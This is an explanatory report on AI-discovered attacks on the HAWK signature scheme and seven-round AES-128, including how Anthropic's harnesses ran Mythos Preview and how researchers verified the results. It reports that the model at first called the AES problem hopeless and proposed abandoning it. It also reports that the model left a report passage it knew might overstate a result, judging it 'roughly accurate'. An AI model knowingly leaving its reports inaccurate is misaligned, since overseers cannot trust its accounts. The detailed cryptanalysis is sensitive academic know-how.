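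The time of the 2013 attack depends on whether one counts encrypting its 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Leurent and Pernot presumably do, since they list the attack at 2^105 steps rather than 2^99. Derbez and colleagues included the encryptions in the 2^113 steps they gave for the simpler version of their attack, but not in the 2^99. If the encryptions are included, speeding up the search cannot bring the total below 2^105 unless the attack also needs less data. Mythos Preview's speed-up reduces only the attacker's own computation. The version with 256 tables takes about 2^99 steps by either count.

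### All ten rounds

The best attack on the full cipher uses structures called bicliques. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published it in 2011. It still goes through every possible key, but it arranges the keys in groups that share part of the computation, so each key takes less work to test. Derbez and colleagues list the attack on AES-128 as requiring 2^126.2 encryptions and 2^88 chosen plaintexts. This is about 3.5 times faster than testing every key separately.

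The biclique attack on eight rounds takes 2^125.3 encryptions, which is little better than the attack on all ten. The method makes brute force slightly more efficient and gains little from having fewer rounds to break. Cryptographers therefore disregard it when they measure the safety margin, which is why Leurent and Pernot could write in 2021 that the best attacks on AES-128 reached only seven rounds.

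### Why the record lasted

The record for time and data from 2013 to 2026 was 2^99 time with 2^105 chosen plaintexts, but attacks published in those years reduced the memory needed. Leurent and Pernot list a later meet-in-the-middle attack that uses the same amount of data but needs 2^81 blocks of memory instead of 2^90, and another that needs only 2^74 blocks if the attacker has 2^113 chosen plaintexts.

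One reason nobody improved the time is that an automated search had left few combinations of the known techniques untried. In 2013, Derbez and Fouque wrote a program that searched almost 2^16 variants of Demirci and Selçuk's original attack. It rediscovered the attacks that Derbez, Fouque and Jean had found by hand, and it found much faster ones on eight rounds of AES-192 and AES-256, but it found nothing that beat 2^99 on seven-round AES-128.

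Research also moved away from improving the best seven-round attacks. Sun, List and Zhang, in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (2026), list eight techniques developed for AES over the previous decade. These produced practical attacks on five and six rounds and some new ones on seven, but none beat the best existing seven-round attacks. Researchers probably had less incentive to reduce the complexity of a 2^99-step attack by a few bits, since nobody will ever run it, whereas a five-round attack can take little enough computation to run and check.

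The automated search also made no use of the S-box's inversion formula. It counted which bytes an attacker must know and how the key schedule connects them, and it treated the S-box as a lookup table linking one byte to another. The three attacks in the meet-in-the-middle line did the same, although only a single S-box separates the ninth key byte from the output of the core. Kara's shortcut could remove the unknown byte at that point from either the attack's table or the guesses, whereas the Möbius bridge, which Mythos Preview built from the inversion formula, removes it from both.

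## How Anthropic ran the model on the two problems

Different researchers at Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the two problems and found the attacks in separate runs. A language model only produces text, so each researcher used a harness, software that lets the model run programs, read files and work alongside other copies of itself. Mythos Preview produced most of the mathematics in both runs. People chose the problems, kept the model working on them and checked the results. For AES, checking the results took far longer than finding the attack.

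### The HAWK run

The HAWK harness resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic ran several copies of the model, which it calls workers, in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The workers could write Python programs, do algebra in the mathematics package Sage, and read published work on cryptography.

The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, most of the operator's advice was about project management, such as how the workers should keep track of ideas and which software libraries they should use to check their calculations.

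The workers began with an extensive literature review, which turned up much of what they needed. Van Gent and Pulles had shown how to recover the secret key from a new automorphism, and Ducas had published an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices similar to those in the attack. The workers still needed a way to calculate such an automorphism from the public key.

Two workers investigated the idea that eventually filled this gap. One rejected it too early as infeasible. The other found a way to exploit it fully, and the two exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack worked. With only one worker, the run might have lost the idea at that rejection. Anthropic's account is only a few sentences long and doesn't include the objection or the answer to it.

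Mythos Preview then wrote programs to carry out and check the whole attack. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in API fees. The operator could test the mathematics by running the attack at HAWK's smallest size. The released program ends by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with the HAWK designers' software.

Straznickas and Weis describe most of the mathematical discoveries in their paper as "AI-assisted" and their own part as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work. AI also helped with the writing. They thank HAWK's designers for helping to credit parts of the attack to earlier authors, and say that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder. A person who borrows a lemma usually remembers its source, but a model can reproduce one from its training data without the source, and an operator from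 outside the field may not recognise the lemma.

### The AES run

For AES, another researcher built a harness in which Mythos Preview could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, and asked it for an attack that improved on the best published ones. The first runs failed. Mythos Preview wrote that the existing attacks were too hard to improve on, and in one message called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". This was a reasonable expectation, given how long the seven-round record had stood.

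Anthropic published the prompts that followed, with their spelling mistakes. The researcher wrote that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In response, Mythos Preview rewrote its harness to instruct the models to look for new ideas. The next runs produced some that helped against six-round AES. The researcher then asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning seven rounds.

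The researcher then sent three more substantive prompts. A few hours later, Mythos Preview was still trying simple attacks, and the researcher told it to look for new attacks. The next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher refused. In the last prompt, sent that night, the researcher repeated that the aim was hard findings rather than easy ones.

These five prompts contain no cryptographic ideas as Anthropic published them, though it cut some words from one. They specify how many rounds to attack and how ambitious to be, and otherwise amount to instructions to keep going.

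Mythos Preview came up with the key idea, the Möbius bridge, after three days, having produced several hundred million tokens (words and pieces of words). It spent a few more days refining the attack, which brought the total to about a billion tokens, or the length of several thousand novels. Spread over a week, that is more than 1,600 tokens a second, much faster than one copy of a model can write, so many copies must have been running at once.

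### The session that produced the idea

Anthropic also published an account of the session in which the idea first appeared. *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) is more than 70 pages long. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while it works through a problem. People wrote only the abstract, and Mythos Preview produced the rest by rewriting the original transcript to make it easier to follow. It kept every action in order and summarised the programs and their output. Readers therefore can't tell how closely the fluent reasoning matches the original, although the account does include dead ends and at least one mistake.

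The document describes a more elaborate setup than the blog post does. The harness ran a "farm" of agents, which were copies of the model with different roles. Some explored known kinds of attack, "inventors" looked for new ones, and a "critic" reviewed the results. Each generation of agents left notes in a shared folder for the next. The folder also held a table of the best published attacks, three research papers and a list of facts about AES that earlier agents had proved. Agents could test attacks on a program that encrypted data under a hidden key. It allowed only 16 checks of a guessed key, to prevent agents from finding the key by trial and error. Agents also had to state which published attack was still better than theirs.

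Before this session, the farm's agents had tried about 200 variants of known attacks on six rounds, and none beat the published record. In a report dated 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced the model, the critic found that none of the previous generation's twelve agents had improved on the best known combination of data, time and memory for any number of rounds. Six of them had separately proved that one family of attacks on seven rounds could do no better than trying every key, and the critic told the next generation to stop proving it.

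The agent in the published session was an inventor, and its task was quite different from the one in the blog post, where the researcher asks for a better attack on seven rounds and the Möbius bridge follows. The inventor was told to create an entirely new family of attacks on six rounds. It could not use any of the five established families as its main approach, including meet-in-the-middle, the family to which the finished attack belongs. Any new mathematical pattern that survived four rounds would count as success, even without an attack. The agent had 30 processor cores and 24 hours.

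Neither the blog post nor the document identifies who wrote these instructions. They contain far more technical detail than any of the researcher's published prompts, including nine suggested directions and a five-step working method. Mythos Preview probably wrote the instructions, since it had also rewritten the harness.

The inventor first read the notes of four earlier inventors and noticed that all of them had studied patterns built from XOR. None had used multiplication and division in the finite field from which the AES S-box is built. The inventor then considered many candidates and rejected nearly all of them. One was to follow the ratio of two bytes instead of their difference, which the inventor recalled as an idea published in 2002. Another was to treat the AES block as a matrix and follow its rank, which fails because the row shift moves each row by a different amount.

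It settled on the cross-ratio, a quantity from geometry that combines four numbers a, b, c and d into one:

(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

The cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 5 is 1.5. Adding 10 to each number doesn't change it, because only the differences matter. Taking reciprocals, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, doesn't change it either. Functions that preserve the cross-ratio are called Möbius transformations.

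Key addition and the inversion in the S-box both preserve the cross-ratio of four bytes, whatever the key. The S-box's other step, the affine map, does not. Most attacks instead follow differences, which pass through the affine map predictably but become unpredictable at the inversion.

In tests on 1,000 random keys, the cross-ratio followed a predictable pattern for two rounds every time, but the pattern broke down in the third. In one experiment, a weaker trace seemed to remain at three, four and five rounds, where input and output cross-ratios matched about three times as often as they would by chance. The agent distrusted this result because a real effect should fade with more rounds, and this one stayed the same. It repeated the measurement with random functions in place of AES and concluded that its measurement method had caused the excess.

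The agent was less careful with its final report, which later agents were to rely on. While rechecking a claim about how many round keys drop out of the calculation, it worked out that only one does in practice, although the report could be read as claiming two. It considered correcting the passage, but judged it "roughly accurate" and left it alone.

The session failed by its own standard because it reached only two of the four rounds it needed. The agent concluded that following single bytes in this way could not produce a new family of attacks. According to Anthropic, later agents read the report and developed the remaining ideas. They must have dropped the ban on meet-in-the-middle attacks, since they used the new way of looking at the S-box to remove a key byte from the 2013 attack on seven rounds.

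An earlier agent had come close by a different approach. It had checked all 16 ways of placing a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds and reported that they all required the same amount of work. Like Derbez and Fouque's automated search, it had ignored the S-box's formula. The published session shows where the idea missing from both searches came from, but not how it was combined with the old attack, because that happened in other sessions.

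### Weeks of checking

Mythos Preview produced the AES attack in about a week. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that they worked several hundred hours, including the time they spent learning enough cryptanalysis to judge the result and preparing the paper. Nasr and Carlini say the model produced the core idea in tens of hours, while they spent hundreds validating it.

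The imbalance was so large because the attack takes about 2^90 steps, which is too many for anyone to run. Nasr and Carlini therefore couldn't check the argument by seeing whether the attack found the key. They had to test the parts separately and try the whole method on a miniature cipher. Both are experienced security researchers, but neither specializes in cryptography, and a specialist might have been quicker.

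Nasr and Carlini designed the numerical checks and asked a language model to perform them. They mainly decided which tests would expose an error, while a model helped to check work that a model had produced. They admit that this division of labour "feels uncomfortable". They estimate that they could have finished the paper about ten times faster if software could verify such attacks without running them.

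Anthropic gives no comparable figure for HAWK. The 60 hours it reports for HAWK include the model's own verification, but not the time people spent reviewing the proofs and preparing the paper. The company says the HAWK attack is much easier to verify because it recovers actual keys. But recovering keys at the smallest size doesn't prove the estimates of how much computation the attack needs at larger sizes, because those estimates depend on the mathematics.

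Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in API usage. This excludes the researchers' salaries, which matter more for AES than for HAWK. It is unclear whether the AES figure includes the early runs in which Mythos Preview gave up.

### How autonomous the model was

Anthropic's descriptions of how independently the model worked vary. In its blog post, Anthropic says Mythos Preview achieved both results "mostly autonomously", but that it worked "semi-autonomously" on HAWK and "almost entirely autonomously" on AES. The strongest claim is in the abstract of the AES paper, which describes the improvements as discovered "autonomously via a large language model fully end to end".

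| Part of the work | HAWK | AES |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Anthropic | Anthropic, which refused a change of cipher |
| Building the harness | Anthropic | A researcher; Mythos Preview then rewrote it |
| Access to the literature | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Keeping the work going | Occasional nontechnical direction | Five published prompts |
| Finding the attack | Mostly Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |
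| Checking it | Mythos Preview wrote a test program; people verified the work | People designed the tests; a language model ran them |
| Preparing the paper | People, with AI help | People |

The claim is strongest for the mathematics. Nasr and Carlini credit the model with the Möbius bridge, the techniques that made it fast enough to be useful, and the arguments that the attack is correct. Nothing in the prompts could have led to the bridge, and the people who ran the model were not specialists, so they were unlikely to have supplied the idea without noticing. In the published session, the model picks the direction itself from a long list of alternatives.

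It is much weaker for the project as a whole. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough of the result for general readers, notes that the model did not decide to study AES or to publish anything. The walkthrough treats Mythos Preview as a tool and Nasr and Carlini as the researchers responsible for the work. They would certainly have had to answer for the paper if it had been wrong.

The prompts are the hardest part to classify. They look trivial, but without them there would probably be no result, because Mythos Preview first declared the problem hopeless and later proposed to abandon it. The person who told the model to carry on with AES did not find the attack, but did judge that the problem deserved more time. Such judgements are a large part of research, so the model was not working fully independently. "Mostly autonomously" is therefore a fair description of how Mythos Preview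 found the attacks, but "fully end to end" overstates it.

Nearly all the evidence about how Anthropic ran the model comes from the company itself, which sells access to its models and chose what to publish. It released only one of the many sessions from the AES run, in rewritten form, and mentions only the prompts it considers substantive. For HAWK, it describes the operator's guidance but doesn't quote it.

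The largest gap in the account is the total number of failures. The AES document shows that many agents failed before one succeeded, but they were all part of a single project. Anthropic doesn't report how many other schemes it had tried by then, how many runs it abandoned or why it picked HAWK. It says it broadened its search after seeing these two results, which suggests that they came early.

The cost of such an attack depends on how many targets Anthropic tried. If it tried only these two, each attack cost about $100,000. If it spent the same amount on each of 50 targets and succeeded only on these two, each successful attack cost about $2.5 million. Anthropic also published no comparison runs with a weaker model in the same harness or with Mythos Preview working alone, so readers can't tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the system around it.

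## The key-recovery attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview's attack calculates, from a HAWK public key, the kind of new automorphism that van Gent and Pulles had warned about. Straznickas and Weis describe the attack in three steps. The attacker uses the public key to construct a lattice in which the automorphism appears as a shortest vector, searches for that vector, and uses it to reconstruct a working key. The constructions take polynomial time, but the searches for short vectors take exponential time.

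### Flipping every other sign

HAWK's keys consist of polynomials in X that obey the rule X^n = −1. Replacing X with −X turns 3 + 2X + 5X² + X³ into 3 − 2X + 5X² − X³, flipping the sign of the odd powers. Straznickas and Weis call this operation τ and write ζ for the root of unity that X stands for, so τ sends ζ to −ζ. Since n is even, (−X)^n also equals −1, so applying τ before or after adding or multiplying polynomials gives the same result. This makes τ a symmetry of HAWK's ring.

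Applying τ to all four polynomials in the secret key B gives another matrix, τ(B). The attacker wants the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which satisfies BV = τ(B). All equivalent keys that satisfy HAWK's equation fG − gF = 1 give the same V up to sign. The public key therefore determines V, but the attacker cannot read V directly from it.

For a toy key with n = 4, let f = 1, g = X, F = 0 and G = 1. Then B has the rows (1, 0) and (X, 1), τ(B) has the rows (1, 0) and (−X, 1), and V has the rows (1, 0) and (−2X, 1).

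An attacker who doesn't know B can still write down equations that V must satisfy. Applying τ twice changes nothing, so τ(V) must be the inverse of V. V has determinant 1 because fG − gF, the determinant of B, is 1. Inverting V therefore takes no division, only swapping the two diagonal entries and changing the signs of the other two, so the condition is a set of linear equations. In the example, τ and inversion both turn V into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2X, 1).

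The public key provides more equations. V must turn Q, the Gram matrix of B, into τ(Q), the Gram matrix of τ(B). The attacker knows both Q and τ(Q), and the earlier condition makes this condition linear too.

For HAWK-512, V has four polynomials with 512 coefficients each, or 2,048 unknown whole numbers. The equations from applying τ twice leave 1,024 unknowns free, and the equations from the public key reduce this to 512. Ordinary linear algebra then gives all the whole-number solutions, which form a lattice of 512 dimensions. HAWK's designers expected attackers to search a lattice of 1,024 dimensions.

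### A slightly stretched grid

This lattice has infinitely many points, and V is among the shortest. Straznickas and Weis measure the length of a matrix by its determinant, and they prove that no nonzero matrix in the lattice is shorter than a matrix with determinant 1. V has determinant 1 for every HAWK key, whatever the size of the entries of B, so drawing the secret numbers from a different range would not have protected HAWK.

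The lattice also has the same shape for every key. A change of variables turns the lattice for any key into the lattice for the simplest key, the identity matrix, without altering any lengths. The attacker can't make this change because it depends on B, but its existence means that every key gives a rotated copy of the same lattice. Straznickas and Weis could therefore work out the shape from the simplest key. For HAWK-512, after rescaling, the lattice is a grid with 257 directions in which neighbouring points are 1 unit apart and 255 in which they are √2 apart.

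Knowing that a lattice is a rotated grid makes its axes easier to find. In 2023, Ducas published an algorithm that finds them by solving SVP in about half the grid's dimension. Applied directly to HAWK-512's 1,024-dimensional lattice, the algorithm requires SVP in dimension 513, which is worse for an attacker than the designers' estimate of 452. On the new lattice it requires dimension 257, or n/2 + 1.

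Ducas's algorithm splits the basis into a front block and a back block and alternates between two SVP computations. One makes the first vector of the back block as short as possible, and the other uses that vector to reduce the front block's volume. The square of this volume is always a whole number, so it can't shrink forever. When it reaches 1, the front block spans part of the plain grid, and the remaining axes are easy to find.

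Ducas proved that every round makes progress on a plain grid, but his proof fails when some spacings are √2, because the step that shortens a vector can stall. Straznickas and Weis, building on work by Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen, proved that when this happens, the other step ensures the round still makes progress.

The algorithm finds all 514 shortest vectors of the HAWK-512 lattice, of which only V and −V lead to the key. The attacker can recognise them by their odd and even coefficients. Changing a number's sign doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so B and τ(B) have the same pattern of odd and even coefficients. V must therefore have the same pattern as the identity matrix, as it does in the example, where the only other coefficient is −2. None of the other 512 vectors has this pattern.

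### From V to a working key

Applying τ to a vector and then multiplying the result by V gives the new automorphism. It can't be one of the 2,048 already known, because it fixes a lattice with half the original number of dimensions, and none of the known ones does. In proving this, the paper wrongly assumes that all the known automorphisms commute with multiplication by X. Luo's symplectic automorphism does not, but the conclusion is still correct.

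In the toy example, the fixed vectors include (1, −X) and (0, 1), and both have length 1 when measured with Q. The matrix with these vectors as its columns is the inverse of B, so inverting it gives the secret key.

Van Gent and Pulles had only estimated how hard it is to find short vectors in the fixed lattice. Straznickas and Weis prove that for V the fixed lattice is a plain grid. Ducas's algorithm therefore applies again and requires solving SVP in dimension at most n/2 + 1. Certain pairs of the shortest vectors give an equivalent key.

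### Why complex conjugation wasn't enough

Earlier attacks on module-LIP used only complex conjugation, a natural choice because it appears in the definition of the public key, Q = B\*B. In 2002, Gentry and Szydlo suggested extending their algorithm to cases where the attacker has partial information about the secret, but only when that information came from complex conjugation. Straznickas and Weis calculated what their method would achieve with conjugation in place of τ. The equations from the public key then remove fewer unknowns, because conjugation is already built into Q. For HAWK-512, the lattice has 768 dimensions instead of 512, and by their estimate the block size falls to a little over 70 per cent of the designers' figure. Complex conjugation, used this way, could therefore also have produced a substantial attack.

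Three symmetries of HAWK's ring undo themselves when applied twice: conjugation, τ, and the combination of the two, which works as well as τ. Other symmetries must be applied more than twice to return to the start, so the trick that made the equations linear fails for them. Straznickas and Weis found no useful replacement.

Most of the attack's components were "well known to the HAWK Team", according to Saarinen's (2026) slides for an August workshop, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. The missing component was a set of equations connecting τ to the public key.

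### What the attack costs

The amount of computation the attack takes depends on how hard each SVP computation is and how many the attacker needs. Straznickas and Weis give one estimate based on the dimension and number of SVP computations in their proof, and a lower estimate based on how lattice reduction usually behaves in practice. The table compares both with the designers' estimate.

| | Designers' estimate | New attack, from the proof | New attack, heuristic |
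|---|---|---|---|
| **HAWK-512** | | | |
| Block size | 452 | 257 | 205 |
| Gates per SVP computation | 2^141 | 2^86 | 2^72 |
| SVP computations | 2^9 | 2^22 | 2^9 |
| Total gates | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| **HAWK-1024** | | | |
| Block size | 940 | 513 | 432 |
| Gates per SVP computation | 2^278 | 2^158 | 2^137 |
| SVP computations | 2^10 | 2^24 | 2^10 |
| Total gates | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

Anthropic wrote that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, and the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that it roughly halves the number of bits of security. "Half" fairly describes the change in block size, which falls to 57 per cent of its old value for HAWK-512 and 55 per cent for HAWK-1024. The exponents in the proof-based totals fall less, to 72 and 63 per cent respectively.

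Most of the difference comes from the number of SVP computations. The designers counted the fewest an attacker could need, 2^9 for HAWK-512, while Straznickas and Weis counted the most their algorithm could need, about 2^22. With 2^9 computations, their total would be 2^95 instead of 2^108. Converting sieve steps into gates also adds about as many bits for a small block size as for a large one, so that part of the exponent doesn't halve either.

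The heuristic column follows the designers' method more closely, and its exponents are 54 and 51 per cent of the old ones. It also shows why Anthropic said that HAWK would need keys twice as long. HAWK-1024 now has a block size of 432, close to the 452 the designers calculated for HAWK-512. HAWK-512 has a block size of 205, close to the 211 they calculated for HAWK-256, their practice target. If HAWK-1024 had to replace HAWK-512, a public key and signature together would take 3,661 bytes, almost as much as the 3,732 bytes of ML-DSA-44.

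Whether HAWK-512 is still out of reach depends on the estimate. A machine that processed a trillion gates a second would need about 10 trillion years for 2^108 gates, but about 67,000 years for the heuristic total, and many machines could share that work. Neither total includes memory access, which can add a lot to the work of a sieve. Anthropic said that HAWK's larger sizes remained impractical to attack, a claim that is much safer for HAWK-1024 than for HAWK-512.

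### The figure of 2^64 for HAWK-256

Anthropic announced a drop from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256, which matches neither of the paper's measures. The 2^38 is the number of steps in one sieve in dimension 129, since 0.292 × 129 is about 38. Counted the same way, the old figure is 2^62, while the paper's 2^74 is a number of gates.

Anthropic doesn't explain the 2^64 figure. It is probably HAWK-256's nominal security level, since designers usually aim for round numbers and 64 bits is half the usual 128. The mismatch exaggerates the improvement by only a factor of four.

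Anthropic also wrote, more misleadingly, that Mythos Preview had "demonstrated" the 2^38 figure. That figure is an estimate for a single SVP computation and leaves out many practical overheads. The real attack took a few hours on a 96-core server. At two billion cycles a second per core, such a server runs about 2^51 cycles in three hours, so the attack must have used thousands of times more than 2^38 basic operations.

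### The keys it recovered

Straznickas and Weis tested the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys they had made with the designers' key generator. Every attempt succeeded. They attacked one of the keys twice, and the two runs produced different but equivalent secret keys.

Almost all the time went into the sieve that searches for the shortest vectors. The program is faster than the algorithm in the proof because it takes some shortcuts. For example, it doesn't wait for the sieve to find all 258 shortest vectors. Two are usually enough, because the attacker can combine them into a lattice with half as many dimensions that still contains V. The program then recovers the key in stages, each solving a HAWK problem half the size of the previous one.

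Straznickas and Weis also ran the program on a single processor core against smaller keys they had generated. It took 0.7 seconds for n = 16, 19 seconds for n = 64 and 8.6 minutes for n = 128. They did not attempt HAWK-512.

These runs are strong evidence that the method works, because an error in the equations for V would almost certainly have prevented the program from finding a key.

### What is proved and what is estimated

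Straznickas and Weis prove that anyone who can solve SVP exactly in dimension n/2 + 1 can recover any HAWK key by doing so a polynomial number of times. The proof covers every power of two from n = 4 upwards and uses no unproved assumptions. It also gives the limit of about 2^22 SVP computations for HAWK-512.

The step counts for these computations are estimates from the formula 2^(0.292 × d), which describes how sieves are expected to behave but which nobody has proved. The proven algorithm that Straznickas and Weis cite takes about 2^d steps in dimension d, or roughly 2^257 for HAWK-512. The designers' figures use the same kind of estimate as the new ones, so the comparison is fair even if both are somewhat wrong.

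The heuristic totals of 2^81 and 2^147 depend on the further assumption that lattice reduction will find V at a smaller block size than the proof guarantees. Straznickas and Weis calculated that block size with a model that agrees with the designers' simulations of the original HAWK lattice to within about 10. They did not run a similar simulation for the new lattice. An error of 10 in the block size would change the totals by about 2.4 bits, which is small compared with the 69 bits that HAWK-512 loses by this estimate.

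The version of the paper that Straznickas and Weis submitted on 3 August to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, the field's main preprint server, gives the same totals as the original release.

### Which schemes and rings are affected

Falcon uses the same ring as HAWK, so τ exists there too, but the attack fails for two reasons. First, Falcon's public key is a quotient of two secret polynomials, reduced modulo a fixed number q, and does not reveal the Gram matrix of the secret key. The attacker can't write down the equations that link V to Q, and without them the lattice is no smaller than before. Second, Falcon's secret matrix has determinant q instead of 1, which makes the counterpart of V far too long to stand out. Straznickas and Weis tried several related approaches against Falcon, and none improved on known attacks. According to Anthropic, the attack does not affect any other signature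 candidate or lattice cryptography in general.

The attack requires a symmetry like τ, which some cyclotomic rings lack. A cyclotomic ring is built from an m-th root of unity, and HAWK-512 uses m = 1,024. Straznickas and Weis prove that such a symmetry exists unless m is 1, 2, 4, a power of an odd prime, or twice such a power. For example, it exists for m = 12 and m = 15 but not for m = 7 or m = 27. The proof that the rest of the attack works covers only powers of two, but Straznickas and Weis expect the attack to work for many of the other values of m that have the symmetry.

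*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* lists changing the ring as a possible repair for HAWK, along with using longer keys. Changing the ring would have been only a partial repair, because the weaker version of the attack, which uses complex conjugation, still works in the rings that avoid τ and reduces the block size there to about 72 per cent. HAWK would also have lost the square grid its design relies on, because the powers of X are not perpendicular in those rings.

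Straznickas and Weis also tried to halve the dimension again, to n/4 + 1, by making the blocks in Ducas's algorithm smaller, but the algorithm then gets stuck before finding all the axes. The new lattice has extra structure that their attack does not use, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could exploit it.

### Other attacks from the same summer

On 25 June, about a month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson and colleagues published their supposed polynomial-time attack, whose fourth assumption turned out to be wrong. The attacker transforms the public key with a random matrix, which changes the associated quaternion problem but not the underlying secret, and checks whether the new problem is easy. If not, the attacker tries another matrix. Each attempt takes polynomial time, so the whole attack does too only if the number of attempts is polynomial.

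An attempt succeeds only if a certain ideal has a single generator. Nelson and colleagues estimated that about one attempt in n would succeed, because they assumed that this ideal was one of roughly n possibilities, at least one of which had a single generator. They had left out the many fractional ideals. After discussions with Daniel Apon and Saarinen, they acknowledged the mistake on 30 June, five days after publication. Independent experiments supported their other three assumptions.

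Saarinen had spent about 48 hours implementing the attack with the help of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. At n = 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, and at n = 16 none of 51 did. This is only weak evidence that success becomes rarer as n grows, because 51 attempts would usually all fail even at the n = 8 success rate. The class number, which roughly determines how rare ideals with a single generator are, provides stronger evidence. Its typical value rose about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330, when n doubled. Saarinen also produced a machine-checked proof that, under explicit assumptions, the attack takes more than polynomial time.

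The other AI-generated attack on HAWK did work. Hengyi Luo, who had discovered the symplectic automorphism in 2024, wrote on NIST's mailing list that GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. The anonymous preprint is dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic published its paper, so the attack was probably independent of Anthropic's. Anthropic had sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June.

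Luo's attack reduces key recovery to a version of SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1 that accepts a vector almost as short as the shortest. For HAWK-512 the dimension is 385, compared with 257 in Anthropic's attack and 452 in the designers' estimate. If exact SVP were necessary, one computation would take about 2^112 sieve steps, compared with 2^75 for Anthropic's attack and 2^132 for the designers' estimate. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, a follow-up preprint extends the geometric idea to module-LIP in rank four.

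Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, presented a third attack, which also needs dimension 3n/4 + 1. They started from the quaternion problem of 2025, in which the attacker looks for a secret quaternion α. Sending each quaternion x to αxα⁻¹ rotates the quaternions. The rotation is unknown to the attacker, but it leaves the ordinary numbers in the algebra unchanged because they commute with α. So the attacker already knows what happens to one of the four coordinates and has to solve a lattice problem only for the other three.

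Mureau and Pellet-Mary tested the later stages of this attack on a laptop. They recovered the secret in about 20 seconds for n = 64. For n = 128, they recovered it in three of ten attempts, and software errors ended the other seven. Unlike Anthropic's method, theirs also applies to rank-two modules other than HAWK's. In the general case, the lattice is not close to a grid, so the attacker can't use Ducas's algorithm to halve the dimension.

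All three successful attacks lead to grids with spacings of 1 and √2, apart from a single direction with spacing 2 in Luo's. Mureau and Pellet-Mary suspected from this that the attacks had hidden similarities. For HAWK-512, their lattice has 513 directions with spacing 1 and 255 with spacing √2. Straznickas and Weis calculated the same counts for their method with complex conjugation in place of τ. The two constructions may therefore be the same attack in different notation. If so, replacing conjugation with τ accounts for the whole difference between 385 and 257.

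## The faster attack on seven-round AES-128

Mythos Preview's AES attack changes one step of the 2013 attack by Derbez and colleagues. The older attack tries all 256 values of a ninth key byte with every guess of the other eight. The new attack checks each guess against the precomputed table without using the ninth byte, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256.

The ninth key byte is an obstacle because the table describes one byte at the end of the four-round core. An attacker who partly decrypts the ciphertexts sees that byte only after AES has passed it through one more S-box and XORed it with the ninth key byte.

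### Möbius transformations and invariants

The idea also works with ordinary numbers. For example, the numbers 3, 4 and 6 exceed a secret number s = 2 by 1, 2 and 4. The table corresponds to knowing only these three differences. The attacker's data correspond to the differences between the reciprocal of s and the reciprocals of the other numbers. These are 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and their reciprocals are 6, 4 and 3.

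Whatever s is, this procedure turns a difference d into

g = s²/d + s

For s = 2 and d = 4, g = s²/d + s = 4/4 + 2 = 3. If s were 3, differences of 1, 2 and 4 would become 12, 7.5 and 5.25. For a fixed s, this rule is a Möbius transformation, a function of the form (px + q)/(rx + t) with p, q, r and t fixed and pt ≠ qr. Any such function can be built by adding constants, multiplying by constants and taking reciprocals.

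An invariant is a quantity that a transformation leaves unchanged. Here, one invariant is the gap between the first and third numbers divided by the gap between the second and third. This ratio is 3/1 = 3 for 6, 4 and 3, and 6.75/2.25 = 3 for 12, 7.5 and 5.25. It stays the same because multiplying by s² stretches every gap equally and adding s doesn't change the gaps. Someone who knows only the differences can calculate the same ratio from their reciprocals, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. This makes it possible to check whether the numbers from the two sides belong together without knowing s.

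The ratio is also the cross-ratio of the original numbers in the order 6, 2, 3, 4. Mythos Preview had settled on the cross-ratio in the session Anthropic published.

### Across the S-box

In AES, s is the unknown value of the core's output byte for one reference message. The attacker encrypts 255 related messages as well, and d is the difference between the reference byte and the corresponding byte of another message. Each table entry determines 255 values of d. The attacker turns the ciphertexts into 255 values of g in three steps:

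1. XOR the reference message's value with each of the others. All of them contain the same ninth key byte, so it cancels. The constant 99 in the S-box cancels too.
2. Undo the rest of the S-box's affine map. It is linear, so the attacker can undo it on a difference without knowing the two values. This leaves the XOR of two inverses.
3. Take the inverse of the result. In the AES field, where addition is XOR, it equals s²/d + s, just as with ordinary numbers.

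Nasr and Carlini call this relation the Möbius bridge. It replaces an unknown key byte with an unknown s, which also has 256 possible values. But s only stretches and shifts the inverses of the differences, so the attacker can look for a match without guessing s by using a fingerprint that neither effect changes. Once a fingerprint matches, the attacker can calculate s from the stored entry and then work out the ninth key byte.

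The bridge can remove only one byte from the guesses, because every other unknown byte goes through at least one column-mixing step before it reaches the core's output. That step blends four bytes and destroys the simple relation.

### A fingerprint for 255 unordered values

A single ratio of gaps is not enough for AES, because the two sides of the attack list their 255 values in different orders. The order depends on a key byte that attackers have not had to guess since 2010, when Dunkelman and colleagues replaced ordered sequences with multisets. To avoid guessing that byte, an attacker needs a fingerprint that does not depend on the order of the values.

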